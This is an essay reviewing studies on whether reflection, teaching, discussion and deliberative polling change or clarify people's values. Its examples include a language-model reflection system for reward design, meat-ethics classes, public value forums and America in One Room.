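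In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) studied an exercise in which people choose between options that trade one feature against another. A computer picks each new question based on their earlier answers. The exercise improved the match between values and choices, but people felt no clearer about their values and no less torn. This is not necessarily a failure, because people who feel no clearer may just have noticed how difficult their decision is. Hoeffler and Ariely's students were likewise less sure of themselves after hard choices than after easy ones.

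### Reflection with a language model

A fixed exercise covers only the considerations its designers thought of. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a system in which people answer a language model's questions about their own reasons. They wanted to model each person's values separately, so that an AI system would not have to follow the average of everyone's.

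In the first study, 21 people watched a blue agent collect apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. They had to decide whether the agent behaved respectfully. The procedure had four steps:

1. The system chose a varied set of examples, and the person said whether each was respectful and why.
2. The language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others to consider.
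3. The person responded to these suggestions and could go back and revise their earlier judgments.
4. The system found the example it was least sure about and asked the person to judge that one too.

After this conversation of about 16 minutes, participants judged 50 scenarios. The model used the conversation to predict their judgments of scenarios it had not discussed with them. Its average accuracy was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. A version without the reflective questions reached 59%. In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when any choice would harm someone. Accuracy was 65% with reflection and 53% without it, but with so few people the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

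In the second study, a simple neural network trained on 30 of a person's own judgments predicted that person better than the reflective conversation did. It reached 79% accuracy but needed five times as many examples.

Only seven of the 21 people in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, revised their judgments. But several said in interviews that the model's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Someone who had never wondered whether the agent should pick up garbage before apples might start to care about the order because it appeared in the model's suggestions.

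This makes the gain in accuracy hard to interpret. People may have explained their existing values more fully, or they may have adopted the model's suggestions and so become easier for it to predict. Participants judged the 50 scenarios only after the conversation, so we don't know what they would have said without it. Blair and colleagues could have found out by asking a randomly chosen group to judge the scenarios first.

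### Teaching the ethics of meat

Decision aids mainly supply facts, whereas a moral argument is meant to change how people see facts they may already know. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether such an argument changes what people do. Cokelet and Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, expected students to buy less meat after studying the argument against eating it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, because philosophy professors are more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but report eating about as much of it.

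The study began with 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it in class for 50 minutes and could watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The others read and discussed an article about giving to charity. The researchers could not fully randomize who studied which topic. In the spring they filled paired classes gradually so that each student's topic would depend largely on chance, but they couldn't do this in the fall.

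About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% for the rest.

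The fall seems to have come from many students buying slightly less meat. Among the frequent buyers whose receipts the researchers checked, only one had clearly become a vegetarian. The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Whichever topic they had studied, 10% of the students who used the vouchers chose a meal without meat or fish. Only a third of students used them, so this is weak evidence against an effect.

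Students' opinions were a poor guide to their purchases. The correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying meat afterwards was only −0.13. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may already have thought eating meat was wrong, and that the class prompted them to act on it. Others may have found ham less appealing without changing their moral opinion. Their receipts would look the same whether they were following a preference they already had or had acquired a new one.

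### Replications

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) repeated the study with 730 students. All of them studied the argument against eating meat, but only half of the classes saw the film. Among students who answered questionnaires both before and after the class, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The film made no detectable difference to their opinions, but it may have affected what they bought.

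| Students | Purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study: meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| First study: charity | 52% | 52% |
| Second study: meat ethics with film | 51% | 37% |
| Second study: meat ethics without film | 50% | 47% |
| Second study: not taking the courses | 52% | 53% |

The 3-point fall among students who did not see the film could be due to chance, although they also bought slightly less meat when the researchers counted cheaper purchases. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the courses, so the difference between the two groups is uncertain. If the difference is real, the film changed what people ate without making them more likely to accept the argument.

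Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment at Occidental College, where economics students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and their health. The share of their meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned roughly to its earlier level by the end of the year. But later data, covering three years and more than 100,000 meals, show an estimated reduction of 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal. Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues tested short videos in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, but the first of their two studies had only 39 participants.

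Other ways of persuading people to eat less meat have a mixed record. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* summarizes a meta-analysis of the most rigorous trials. It concludes that no approach is well validated for reducing consumption of meat and animal products overall, although people seem more willing to cut down on red and processed meat. Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that two evaluators were critical of the meta-analysis on the whole and wanted a more systematic approach.

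### Persuasion in the classroom

The teaching in these studies may have been biased, because students read an article on only one side, although their teaching assistants presented objections in class. In the first study, all the assistants who taught meat ethics were vegetarians, and the share of students who condemned factory-farmed meat ranged from 27% to 59% depending on who taught them. In the second study, students' opinions also moved against meat when their assistant said that he or she was not a vegetarian. The shift therefore didn't require a vegetarian teacher, but these results don't show what students would have thought after reading an equally good article on the other side.

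The second study also showed some signs of group pressure. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Pledges were also more common when an assistant had said they were vegetarian (31%) than when an assistant had said they were not (20%).

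People may also resist arguments that threaten something they enjoy, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In the first study, students who had read Singer's argument against spending money on luxuries were *less* inclined to give up luxuries than students who had studied meat. They may have been defending their spending. They may also have realized for the first time how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts things like $200 a month on restaurant meals as luxuries. In that case, they learned something about the option even though they moved away from the argument's conclusion.

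Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat as their topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think people should eat less factory-farmed meat. If those philosophers are right, the students' opinions improved. But this standard comes from experts, like the ranking of jams in Wilson and Schooler's experiment, so we can't use it to judge whether the students' opinions came closer to their own values.

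### The public value forum

A student can condemn factory farming without deciding how much a cheaper or tastier lunch is worth. Similarly, Gregory (2002) complains in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions* that public consultations typically produce long lists of concerns without helping anyone weigh one against another. Gregory cites interviews with people involved in planning for American river basins, in which fewer than half said that taking part had helped to clarify the issues.

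Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel developed the public value forum in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*. Members of the public discuss an issue as they would in a focus group, but they also state their values formally so that analysts can combine them with experts' estimates of what each policy would do. The researchers held two forums in West Germany on long-term energy policy.

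Participants first need a list of objectives. For a related German project, Keeney, Renn and colleagues drew up a "value tree", in which broad aims branch into more specific criteria (*Sozialverträglichkeit von Energieversorgungssystemen*). The tree combined the concerns of nine interest groups, so it was less likely to omit an important objective.

To see how the remaining steps could work, suppose experts score two energy plans on three objectives from 0 to 100, with 100 as the best score.

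| Plan | Low bills | Few accidents | Clean air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict energy saving | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Mixed supply | 80 | 60 | 60 |

A participant feels that strict saving is the better plan. The interviewer then asks about one trade-off at a time. The participant says that moving from the worst to the best result on bills would be worth as much as doing so on both other objectives together. This gives bills a weight of 0.5 and the other two a combined weight of 0.5. Strict saving then scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 90 = 55, and mixed supply scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70.

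The participant's overall judgment conflicts with their own weights. The two plans would tie if bills had a weight of one third, so the participant can ask whether low bills deserve more weight than that. If not, they can lower the weight and keep their original choice. They might realize that the list lacks something they care about, such as not leaving waste for later generations. Or they may decide that they gave too little thought to people who struggle to pay their bills, and switch to mixed supply.

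Keeney and colleagues found substantial conflict between people's formal and intuitive judgments. Participants were eager to resolve it and did so during the forum, usually by moving toward more moderate policies. This resembles reflective equilibrium, since people can revise either judgment. But the reason for the shift is unclear. Some participants may have noticed drawbacks they had overlooked in a more extreme policy, while others may have compromised between their intuition and the model's result because they were uncomfortable disagreeing with their own numbers.

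The method also assumes that people are willing to accept less of one objective to get more of another. Gregory describes research by the psychologist Jonathan Baron on protected values, which people refuse to give up for any amount of something else. A participant who feels this way about nuclear accidents cannot express that view as a weight such as 0.4. If the interviewer insists on a number, the participant may give a meaningless one.

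A forum takes a lot of time and money, so Keeney and colleagues thought it would mainly suit small groups of opinion leaders and representatives of interest groups. One patient and one doctor could go through the same steps more cheaply.

### Talking about health

Health economists usually ask people to value illnesses in a single interview, with no chance to talk to anyone. In *Does the process of deliberation change individuals' health state valuations?*, Robinson and Bryan (2013) let participants discuss the questions and then answer again. They used the person trade-off, in which people judge how many patients with one condition would have to be treated to do as much good as treating a given number with another. Participants had time to consider and discuss what living with a particular disease would be like (ISPOR, *Let's Think for a Minute*, 2013). Afterwards, 74% changed their valuations,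 and the group's average values changed too.

Robinson and Bryan argue that this challenges the idea that people already have preferences about health states. But some people would have changed their answers without any discussion. Students in Benjamin and colleagues' study made the same investment choices again a few weeks later, and their untutored answers differed 27.5% of the time. At that rate, someone who answered four questions would have a 72% chance of changing at least one. The comparison is rough because the tasks and delays differed, but it shows why researchers need a control group that answers twice without discussion.

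Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2019), in *The effect of reflection and deliberation on health state values*, ran a similar study with 57 people in the United Kingdom, using the time trade-off method. Individual answers changed a great deal, but the averages stayed much the same because the changes canceled out. This might reassure a health service that uses only averages, but it would not reassure a patient. Someone whose value for a condition falls from 0.8 to 0.4 is now willing to give up 60% of their remaining years to avoid it, instead of 20%.

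Karimi and colleagues also examined the group discussions, which brought out little new information and did not make people's reasoning more consistent. Participants mostly exchanged personal beliefs, and when they disagreed, they accepted that others held different opinions without adopting them. This is some evidence against strong group pressure, but it gives little support to the remedy thesis. At the end, participants were still unsure of their values and of whether their own experiences were relevant.

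### When jurors change their minds

If discussion among people who know little achieves little, information may matter more. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer examined this in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), using a citizens' jury Niemeyer had organized in Australia. In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence from witnesses and then discusses a public question. These 12 jurors considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through rainforest in Queensland.

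The jurors reported their attitudes at the start, after the information phase and after the formal discussion. Most of the change took place during the information phase, when they visited the road, read about the issue and listened to witnesses. Goodin and Niemeyer argue that much of deliberation happens inside a person's head, before any formal debate.

The timing does not separate the effects of information from those of private thought, because the jurors were learning and thinking at the same time. They could also talk informally during the first phase. The formal discussion might have moved them more if it had come first, because by the end they may already have made the changes they were most ready to make.

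*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Cynthia Farrar, James Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in Connecticut that dealt with the problem of order. Participants discussed two local issues, a proposed airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. A randomly chosen half discussed the airport first, and the rest began with revenue sharing. The researchers surveyed everyone between the two discussions, so they could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had not yet done so. Discussion only slightly changed opinions about the airport, which people already knew a lot about, but it had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few had thought about. So discussion can change opinions on unfamiliar questions, which are the ones the remedy thesis is mainly about.

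### A weekend with 500 voters

The Connecticut experiment was part of a deliberative poll, a method that Fishkin developed. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, give them briefing materials that people on different sides have checked, and bring them together. Participants talk in small groups with a moderator and put questions to experts. They then answer the survey again in private, and nobody asks them to reach an agreement.

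The best-known American example is America in One Room, which Fishkin and colleagues report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). In September 2019, 523 registered voters from a national sample spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys but did not attend.

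Some opinions changed greatly. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from about four-fifths before the event to about two-fifths afterwards. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from about three-fifths to about one-fifth. The two parties moved closer together on most of the issues where they had been furthest apart, and participants felt more warmly toward the other party.

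*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin et al., 2024) reports that participants still differed from the control group about a year later in how they intended to vote and in whether they voted. The paper attributes this to a lasting interest in politics. This is not evidence that the changes in policy opinions lasted, because people can stay more interested in politics while their views on immigration or taxes drift back.

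These results count against a simple version of motivated reasoning. If people had used the briefings only to defend their existing beliefs, the parties' views should have stayed the same or moved further apart. The results are less informative about group pressure, because people who have spent a pleasant weekend with their opponents may soften their answers out of politeness, even in a private survey.

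Robert Luskin and colleagues (2022) looked for group pressure more directly in *Deliberative Distortions?*, using data from small groups in 21 deliberative polls. If members were conforming to one another, opinions within each group should have become more alike, but there was only a faint tendency for this to happen. Groups did not usually move toward extremes or toward the views of their more socially advantaged members. These findings suggest little pressure within the groups, but everyone at a poll hears much the same experts and reads the same briefing. A slant in either would move all the groups in the same direction, so comparing them would not reveal it.

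Luskin and colleagues describe the aim of deliberation as bringing people closer to the attitudes they would have with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody can check how close the participants came, because those preferences are idealized. The clearest improvements in these trials are in factual beliefs, and none of the trials shows that people's preferences improved. For example, patients who used decision aids estimated risks more accurately, but this doesn't show that their preferences were better.

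Organizers could still test whether a poll's results depend on how they ran it. They could randomly assign participants to briefings that were all accurate and fair to both sides but presented the arguments in different orders. If the groups settled on different opinions, as the two stoma patients did after hearing the same arguments in opposite orders, the poll would have helped create the opinions it reported. America in One Room gave all its participants the same briefing, so it could not have detected such an effect.
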